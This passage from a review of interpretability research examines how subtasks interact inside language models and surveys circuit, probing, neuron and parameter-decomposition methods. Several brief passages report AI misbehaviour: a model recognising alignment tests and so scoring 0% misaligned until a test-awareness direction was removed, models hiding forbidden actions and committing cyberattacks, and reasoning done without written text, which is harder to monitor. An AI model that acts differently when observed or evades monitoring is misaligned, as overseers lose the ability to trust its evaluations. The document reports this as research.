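The best combination fixed only 8.9% of hallucinations. Of its components, only the MLP block in layer 24 had contributed noticeably to hallucinations when the researchers changed it alone. The heads with the largest individual effects did worse. These results fit the idea that individual effects are a poor guide to joint ones, but they don't measure an interaction, because the researchers didn't test the parts of each combination separately with the same changes.

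#### Searching for the responsible inputs

Aghzal and colleagues next asked which part of the prompt leads the model to write "Search". The model gave the word a probability of 0.33 after they added noise to the action list, 0.67 after noise in the task description, and 0.68 after noise at the start of the selector, the field that names the page element. So the action list affects the output even when the model's choice isn't on it. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 recovered the lost probability, but layer 27 is the model's last, so this is little evidence of where the computation happens. Restoring only one layer's attention output or MLP output recovered at most 0.08.

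For valid actions, the input that mattered varied between steps. In about half of them, the agent had already used the same selector value in an earlier step, so the value appeared in both the action list and the history. Adding noise to the list changed the model's choice only when the list was the sole source. The list and the history therefore acted as an OR gate, since either could supply the value. This redundancy arose from the agent's own earlier actions, so testing only the first step of each episode would miss it.

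Patching also requires a pair of comparable prompts, which the researchers struggled to construct. They tried removing the valid action the model had chosen and running the model again, but it hallucinated only 38% of the time. One step later, the model chose the same page element in the original and altered runs in 28% of cases, and the pages it reached had a word overlap of 0.52. With IOI, a researcher can swap one name and keep everything else fixed, but here a single change soon produces a different website visit.

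#### Prediction and steering without an explanation

Other methods worked much better. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict hallucinations from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe ranked a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Steering the model along the weights of a similar probe, trained at layer 17 and at the start of the selector, fixed up to 85% of hallucinations and broke 7% of valid actions.

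At the original rate, 326 of 1,000 actions would be hallucinations. Steering would reduce this to about 96, but the best change to components only to about 313. An action counts as valid if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task, so these figures don't show that the agent would complete more tasks.

The steering direction also depended on the format of the prompt. When the researchers rewrote the JSON action list as a numbered list, both the probe and the steering became much less effective. The direction therefore seems to mix information about hallucination with information about the list's format. A pretrained sparse autoencoder did not help, because the features that best distinguished hallucinated actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. However, the researchers applied it only at the last layer, and it came from a model of ordinary text rather than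 of agents.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed across many components and that methods for scoring single components can't explain it. The evidence supports this, at least for the methods they tried on this 7-billion-parameter model. The components' effects could still add up, though. If many small contributions summed along one direction, the model's errors would also be hard to repair by changing a few components and easy to repair by steering. The clearest sign of interaction in the study is in the inputs, where the list and the history can substitute for each other.

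### Changes of strategy at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. They judged that near-complete explanations were still far out of reach. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

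Their main example is Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test, or how that ability interacts with the rest of the model.

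The Google DeepMind team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would be evidence of progress on the real goal. This is partly a reaction to its 2024 research on sparse autoencoders. The team had measured how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little from better scores about what the autoencoders were good for. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few readable features would perform better on new kinds of data, which was mostly false. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious research could succeed with time. One commenter on the team's post objected that scientists can rarely predict how their most important discoveries will be useful, so choosing projects by expected impact may steer people away from such discoveries.

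Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating incidents in which Claude and other models behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. The team also continues some basic research, with more interest in describing models at other levels of abstraction.

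The two announcements show where experienced researchers expect progress, but they are weak evidence about how subtasks interact. A team might give up on complete explanations because subtasks interact too strongly, because labelling millions of features takes too long, or because other work is more urgent. Lindsey mainly cites urgency. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations with different trade-offs, so a researcher can reasonably pursue one without believing the other will fail.

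### Readable neurons

While these teams were lowering their ambitions, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire became more optimistic. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had been wrong to give up on single neurons. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of functions to gradual generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The percentages depend on how one defines a single function and how many weak activations one counts, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

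A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP parts, known as experts. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, based partly on which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. Replacing a disabled neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

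In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero on every pass. The model's average prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. Because this removed thousands of activations at once, the rise includes the effect of every interaction among them, so these effects were either small in total or cancelled out. Researchers could then ignore most activations on any one token, which would make the problem much smaller.

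However, the result is an average over text, and most text doesn't require several difficult steps. The paper describes restoring a further class of activations to recover reasoning, which suggests that the average hides some damage to harder tasks. The strong activations that remained account for most of the model's performance, and the result doesn't show how they interact.

Larger models may also have more interactions between neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. These form about 400 times as many pairs, each a possible interaction.

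#### What readable parts would settle

If most neurons are interpretable, some of the problems with small circuits would be easier to solve. Researchers could group neurons into subtasks by what they do, instead of relying on laborious manual tests. They could also disable one subtask with less risk of disabling another, since circuits of single neurons are more specific to a task than circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks.

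Readable neurons might also help researchers find backups. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore miss most of them. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers could use neuron descriptions to choose a short list to disable together. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

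That neuron has a simple description, but whether "John" is the right answer depends on the rest of the circuit. The same is true of neurons in general. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's roles partly by the other components it works with, so describing a role requires some knowledge of those components. A description of when a neuron fires doesn't show what happens when that neuron and another fail together. Researchers could extend the replacement test by predicting many neurons' activations at once. If recovery stayed near 73% as they replaced more neurons on a multi-step problem, that would be good evidence that separate descriptions can be combined.

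The data used to describe the neurons also matter, because a description that fits ordinary text may not cover what a neuron does on an unusual task. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that a major aim of the field was to predict how models will behave in untested situations. In the web agent, for example, just changing the format of a list weakened a direction that had worked well.

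### Several steps without written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes some of these problems easier. If a model solves the baker's problem by writing "24 − 9 = 15", a researcher can see which numbers and which operation it chose. The researcher can also change the text to "24 − 6" and see whether the answer changes, without identifying any circuits. The written text separates some of the steps and shows the results that pass between them, but it is incomplete. Later tokens can also draw on activations from earlier positions, and models may leave out considerations that affected their answer.

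The advantage of being able to read a model's written reasoning is shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model does several steps internally, the result of one subtask reaches the next only as activations. Five subtasks in a single pass can form 26 different groups of two or more that might interact, and none of these interactions would appear in the text.

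Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a tool for reading such intermediate results. It estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the model's later output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the layer's activations into words. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably.

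The J++ lens can reveal that "Texas" is present between "Dallas" and "Austin", but it still uses one fixed linear map per layer, so it treats the effect of that concept as the same in every context. Interventions like the swap from Texas to California are still needed to find out whether the model uses the concept and whether another path would replace it.

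## Tests of methods meant to capture dependence between parts

Most circuit studies score parts one at a time, so they reveal dependence only when researchers later disable several parts together. Conditional co-ablation tests for dependence directly, but researchers must first supply a set of important heads. Several newer methods look for joint effects from the start, whether among attention heads, words in a prompt or pieces of the model's weights.

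### Scoring heads in sets

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues introduced JuntaLearner in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a sequel to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. JuntaLearner searches for sets of attention heads that cause a lot of damage when disrupted together, and it can hold backup components fixed during the test.

The second idea comes from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. Her throw does have an effect if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. A fact held fixed in this way is called a witness.

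In a language model, the witnesses are components downstream of the patched set $M$, held at their values from the clean run. The loss from noising $M$ with witnesses $W$ is then

$$L_{M;W} = Y(\text{clean run}) - Y(M \text{ corrupted},\ W \text{ held clean})$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference and all other components recompute as usual. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers have a loss of 0.74 without witnesses and the name movers only 0.14, so the backups look more important. With witnesses, averaged over different choices of $W$, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This matches what the heads do in the intact model.

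Pinning also blocks effects that normally pass through the witness. S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so holding the name movers at their clean values would hide much of the S-inhibition heads' effect. Averaging over many witness sets reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Testing every set of heads is impossible, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth testing:

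1. Every head starts with the same inclusion score.
2. The algorithm adds random noise to the scores and selects the $k$ heads with the highest totals. It does this several times to get several sets.
3. If the researcher wants witnesses, it picks some of the heads downstream of each set at random.
4. It patches each set with corrupted activations, holds the witnesses at their clean values and measures the loss.
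5. It adjusts the inclusion scores to make damaging sets more likely, using an approximate gradient.
6. It repeats these steps while reducing $k$ in stages. The default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The final ranking orders heads by the sum of their gradients over the whole run, with a limit on each step's contribution. The top heads form the circuit.

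The large early sets are meant to catch backup heads, since redundancy among three heads shows up only when a set contains all three. But a random set of 20 heads out of 144 has about a 2% chance of containing a particular pair and about a 0.2% chance of containing a particular trio. The gradient may help by showing that the third head matters once the other two are patched. Redundancy among several heads could still be easy to miss in a short run.

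#### Necessity and specificity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure a circuit's necessity as well as its faithfulness. Their "kill" score is the loss from patching the circuit divided by the loss from patching all the candidate heads. The score can exceed 1. In the earlier IOI measurements, ablating the 26-head circuit did more damage than ablating all 144 heads, which would give the circuit a score of 1.29.

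A circuit could also score well on kill because it contains parts that every task needs. The third measure, "net", subtracts the average damage to a set of other tasks, $T$:

$$\text{net} = \min(1, \text{kill}) - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(0, \text{kill}_j)$$

Suppose a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The −0.2 is an improvement and counts as zero, so the average damage to the other tasks is 0.15 and the net score is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

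The main experiments tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated list of words, and tracking which object is in which box. The table averages results over the 15 combinations of model and task, with more weight on small circuits. "Edge attribution" uses gradients to estimate the effects of noising, and MAttr is a recent method trained to keep a circuit while patching everything outside it.

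| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Edge attribution | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is hardly better than noising each head separately. The table's first row is optimistic because the researchers chose its settings using the same scores it reports. The gap is probably small partly because noising heads separately already finds heads that depend on one another and misses mainly backup heads.

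Witnesses contributed little to these results, and the default settings for all three models use none. Pinning all eligible heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them helped on every model, compared with training on single heads throughout. These comparisons are estimates from a statistical model fitted to 572 training runs, not direct measurements.

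Joint selection may matter more in larger models. On Llama, JuntaLearner's default setting beat all the other methods on every measure with the five tasks pooled. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the advantage of choosing heads jointly, rather than ranking them one at a time, grew with model size, though its tests concerned gender bias, which is quite different from those five tasks.

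The compute JuntaLearner needs doesn't depend on the number of candidate heads. On Llama, the method took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising each head separately. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than separate noising.

The method's main limitation for studying how subtasks combine is that it ranks heads individually. The ranking doesn't show which heads depend on one another or how large any interaction is. To find that out, researchers would still have to ablate groups of the top heads together.

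### The MIB benchmark

Researchers had compared circuit methods on different tasks with different measures, so Mueller and colleagues created MIB, a shared benchmark. One part tests how well a method finds circuits, and the other tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

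In the circuit part, a method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. MIB measures the faithfulness $f$ of each and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. A high CPR means the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means they perform it about as well as the full model. If one method's circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.3 and another's all had 0.9, the first method would have the better CPR (1.3 against 0.9) and the second the better CMD (0.1 against 0.3). CMD matters more to a researcher who wants to explain the model, including the parts that hurt its performance.

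Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with MAttr, running JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on each of MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the better CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr, and also on kill and net. Each method did well on the kind of test it trains for. MAttr trains by patching everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself.

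MIB evaluates each task separately. The science questions require a model to know the answer and to pick the matching letter, but a circuit gets one score for the whole task. A method could therefore do well on MIB without showing how the two abilities depend on each other.

### Separating joint information from separate information

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a calendar task to study how a model combines two steps. In a typical prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to supply the date that falls the same length of time after May 13. With $A$, $B$ and $C$ as the three given months, the model has to find the gap $B - A$, which is not stated in the prompt, and add it to $C$. Counting around the twelve-month cycle, the answer is $D = C + B - A$, which is July in this example.

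The researchers ran the model on all 1,728 combinations of three months and recorded the residual stream $\phi$ at the last token. They then divided each activation into parts that depend on one month, on two or on all three:

$$\phi(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}$$

This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, where ANOVA stands for analysis of variance. Each term is an average with the smaller terms subtracted:

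$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{ABC}[\phi], \qquad h_A = \mathbb{E}_{BC}[\phi] - \mu, \qquad h_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_{C}[\phi] - \mu - h_A - h_B$$

The subscripts on $\mathbb{E}$ show which months the average runs over. The other terms for one or two months have the same form. $h_{ABC}$ is the remainder, so the equation is always exact, as is the expansion of a joint ablation into interactions.

An invented example with only two months and one number per prompt shows how the method works.

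| $A$ | $B$ | $\phi$ | $\mu$ | $h_A$ | $h_B$ | $h_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | 9 | 7 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| January | February | 3 | 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| February | January | 7 | 7 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| February | February | 9 | 7 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The overall average is 7. The two prompts with $A$ = January average 6, so $h_A$ is −1 for January. In the first row, the joint term is 9 − 7 + 1 − 1 = 2. It is +2 when the months match and −2 when they differ, so it depends only on the gap between them. The usual four-run interaction is 9 − 3 − 7 + 9 = 8, which is four times the size of the joint term.

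In the real task, information about the gap $B - A$ can appear only in $h_{AB}$ or a higher term. Knowing only one of the two months gives no information about the gap, because the other month takes every value equally often. For the same reason, information about the answer $D$ can appear only in $h_{ABC}$.

#### From a pair of months to the answer

In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the pair term $h_{AB}$ depended largely on the gap. The three-way term had little structure until around layers 17 and 18, when it quickly came to depend on the answer. Its share of the variation in the activations rose sharply at the same depth, while the share of $h_{AB}$ fell.

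Arora and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these terms. They counted the model as correct if the right month was among its top three predictions, which happened for 85.4% of the prompts.

| Test at one layer | Two-way term $h_{AB}$ | Three-way term $h_{ABC}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the term | Largest loss around layers 15–17 | Large loss after layer 17 |
| Keep only the term and the overall mean | Preserves accuracy until about layer 17 | Raises accuracy above the normal level in later layers |
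| Change the term to match another gap or answer | Shifts the answer from about layer 14 to 17 | Shifts the answer from layer 18 onwards |

In a final test of the link between the two steps, the researchers removed $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 and let the model continue. $h_{ABC}$ then did not rise at layer 18 as it usually does. The three-way term recovered some structure later but remained much weaker than normal. This is direct evidence that one subtask depends on another, and it shows roughly where in the network this happens.

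Pair terms were also partly interchangeable between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pair term from a version of the task about clock hours could replace the missing pair term in the months version and restore accuracy. Using the months term in the clock-hours version worked less well. Three-way terms transferred inconsistently until the researchers rotated one task's representation to align with the other's. Pair terms therefore seem easier to reuse across tasks than three-way terms.

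The pair term also came before the three-way term in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes. In the Gemma models, the change took several layers.

#### Structure without a causal role

The other two pair terms, $h_{BC}$ and $h_{CA}$, also depended strongly on the differences between their months, but removing them had almost no effect on accuracy. The same structure appeared when a prompt listed three months and asked for the second, so it probably comes from how month names occur together in text. The three-way term, in contrast, stayed negligible in prompts that didn't require the calculation. A researcher who looked only at structure would have identified three pairwise steps, but the model uses only one.

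Co-occurrence doesn't explain every learned joint term. *PolySAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder that can multiply features when it reconstructs an activation. The strength of these products was almost uncorrelated with how often the features occurred together ($r = 0.06$), and some made sense as combinations, such as "coffee" and "star" for Starbucks. Still, a product that helps reconstruct an activation may be as inactive in the model's computation as $h_{BC}$, so it needs a causal test too.

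Functional ANOVA measures how the model combines pieces of information, but it doesn't identify which components combine them. Many heads and MLP blocks could contribute to $h_{AB}$, and their effects on it might or might not be additive. The researcher must also know the relevant variables and write a sensible prompt for every combination of their values. With twelve values each, three variables require 1,728 prompts and five require 248,832, even with only one wording per combination. A word problem with several numbers, verbs and questions would soon require too many prompts to be practical.

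### Searching for a few strong interactions

If most interactions are close to zero, researchers can look for the large ones without testing every combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) applies this idea to the inputs of language models. The method hides some of the words in a prompt, records the model's output, and repeats this with other words hidden. In "Her acting never fails to impress", scoring words separately gives a misleading account of "never" and "fails", because the positive meaning comes from the two together.

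Let $f(S)$ be the output when only the words in $S$ remain. SPEX represents it as a sum over groups of words $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of the words in $T$. For a prompt of two words it is

$$F(\{1,2\}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(f_{\text{both}} - f_1 - f_2 + f_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

which is a quarter of the four-run interaction. This is functional ANOVA again, for variables with only two values, visible and hidden.

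A prompt of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ coefficients. Kang and colleagues make the search possible by assuming that all but a small number of coefficients are near zero (sparsity) and that the large ones involve few words, usually fewer than five. They choose which words to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. Each choice mixes many coefficients together, but if only a few are large, the algorithm can work out which ones.

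SPEX can find interactions among about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. On film reviews and two kinds of reading questions, it predicted the model's outputs up to 20% better than additive methods. But explaining a single prompt with 100 inputs takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by adding a third assumption, based on their observation that when a group of three words had a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually did too. ProxySPEX hides words at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output from which words are visible, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set of trees. ProxySPEX has more difficulty finding interactions that don't follow this pattern between groups and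 their pairs, as the researchers' simulations confirmed.

Suppose three heads back each other up, so that any one of them is enough to produce an answer worth 1. If each head is independently turned off half the time, a given head affects the answer only when the other two are off, which happens a quarter of the time. The coefficients for the single heads, the pairs and the trio then all have the same size, 1/8. Random ablation can therefore reveal a backup that ablation in the intact model would miss, but only by studying a model with about half of the tested heads missing.

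#### From words to attention heads

Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as the inputs. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about American history and studied three layers at a time, or 96 heads. For each group of layers, they ran about 5,000 tests, zero-ablating random heads and recording the accuracy. They then used the results to choose which heads to remove, and the choices made with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than those made with an additive model.

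Interactions accounted for more of the result in deeper layers, especially those between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer can't change each other's outputs, so their effects must combine later. Little computation is left in the last three layers, and some of the apparent interaction may come from measuring accuracy instead of logits.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ProxySPEX with a simpler method that ignores interactions. Both searched for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the baker's. The simpler method did about as well with 300 tests as ProxySPEX did with 500. But 500 tests is only a tenth of the number used in the original ProxySPEX experiments, and the search covered only 96 of the model's 1,024 heads. The result suggests that additive scores are enough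 to find a few important heads, but it doesn't show how those heads combine to solve a problem.

#### How well the sparsity assumption holds

Direct checks on language models support the claim that interactions between parts of the input are sparse. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a model's output for every possible way of masking the input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that most interactions were near zero in several models of up to 7 billion parameters. The first check is stronger because it shows that leaving out the small interactions causes little error, whereas many near-zero interactions could still add up to a large one.

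However, even a small share of the possible interactions can be a large number. With 10 inputs, 3% is about 31 interactions, and with 20 it would be over 31,000, unless the share falls as the input gets longer. These checks also covered only interactions among words, and there is much less evidence that interactions among components are sparse. In the IOI circuit, all 36 interactions between S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them had the same sign, which suggests that dependence between neighbouring steps can be spread over many pairs.

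*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises the evidence that SPEX agrees with human judgement. One of SPEX's test sets, HotpotQA, contains questions that require facts from several articles. People listed the sentences needed for each answer but didn't mark how the facts combine, so agreement with their lists can't confirm that SPEX correctly identified how they combine. Even an accurate list of interactions may be hard to understand.

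### Decomposing weights before choosing a task

The methods above all begin with a task or a prompt, so if the task mixes two mechanisms, the method may return both as one. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this by splitting the model's weights into parts first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be necessary on any one input, and that each be simple.

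Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a stricter version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ in its input and writes the direction $u_c$ to its output. A separate network predicts how necessary each piece is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. VPD multiplies each piece by some $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and trains the pieces so that the model's output stays nearly the same. Necessary pieces have to stay, but the others should be removable, partly or fully, in any combination. VPD can't test every combination, so it tests random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

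Allowing any combination of pieces to be removed matters when parts interact. Suppose one piece raises the right answer's score by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would discard both. VPD has to keep both because removing either one alone changes the output.

If two pieces back each other up, so that either is enough, VPD can satisfy its requirement by marking one as necessary and the other as removable. The pressure to mark as few pieces as possible favours this solution. VPD may therefore leave out half of an OR gate on any given input, just as a minimal circuit does.

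Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Some pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, so studying each head separately would have split them. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit how the model predicts emotions.

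The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the pieces marked as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which was its loss after about 12% of training. Pieces that seem unnecessary can also do great damage in the wrong combination. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. After 160 steps, it differed by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such combinations may not be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at 160 steps.

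VPD also depends on parts being active at different times. A LessWrong commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* wrote that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Two subtasks that always occur together in one dataset are less of a problem, because VPD trains on varied text where they may occur separately.

#### Larger models, one matrix at a time

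*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) presents the newest version, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the model's activations, and the piece is active only when its feature is. It also trains the pieces to reproduce their own matrix's output instead of the whole model's, which makes training easier in deep networks.

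This allowed Cao and colleagues to use a model as large as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, but their main comparison decomposed only one matrix in each of three models. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model acting as judge had to pick the odd one out of five passages, four that activated one piece and one that activated another. It succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is no better than guessing. VPD's pieces therefore seem much less meaningful in a larger model, at least in this setup.

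ASPD drops VPD's tests of removing pieces in different combinations, because Cao and colleagues found that they had mixed or harmful effects. The version that reaches larger models thus gives up the part of the method most relevant to joint failures. To link pieces together, ASPD uses the score

$$\text{Interact}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[g_{c_2} e_{c_1}\right]\,(u_{c_1} \cdot v_{c_2})$$

where $e_{c_1}$ is how strongly the first piece writes and $g_{c_2}$ is 1 when the second piece is active and 0 otherwise. The score is large when the first piece writes in a direction that the second reads and both are active on the same tokens. Despite its name, it measures how one piece may feed another, not whether their effects are additive. Parallel backups could get a score of zero.

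Cao and colleagues used these scores to recover parts of the IOI circuit that handle duplicate detection, induction, S-inhibition and name moving, without specifying which heads were in the circuit. They tested some of the links by intervening on the weights. These results are encouraging because the links join neighbouring subtasks, but the steps of IOI were already known.

### How the methods compare

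The table leaves out two techniques from the earlier experiments. One groups examples before looking for circuits, which separates mechanisms that operate on different prompts. The other uses response maps to describe how one head affects another.

| Method | What it finds | Largest model in these studies | Main cost | Dependence it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | Heads that do damage as a set | Llama-3.1-8B | A fixed training run for each task | Which heads interact, and redundancy among many heads |
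| Functional ANOVA | Joint information about several inputs | Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | Prompts multiply with every variable | Interactions between components |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | A few strong interactions among words or heads | Llama-3.1-8B for heads | Thousands of runs per prompt or group of layers | Many weak interactions; ProxySPEX also misses non-hierarchical ones |
| VPD | Pieces of weights needed on each token | 67 million parameters, nearly the whole model | Training on the whole model, with a search for bad combinations | Backups, and mechanisms that are always active together |
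| ASPD | Pieces of weights tied to features | Qwen-3-8B, one matrix | Training for each matrix | Backups, and damage from joint removal |

None of these studies tests a method's explanation of a task with many interacting subtasks. The calendar study comes closest. It shows one step feeding another and what happens to the second when the first fails, but the task has only two steps and a known formula for the answer. HotpotQA questions and GSM8K problems can require more steps, but researchers using them looked for influential sentences or important heads and did not identify the model's internal steps.
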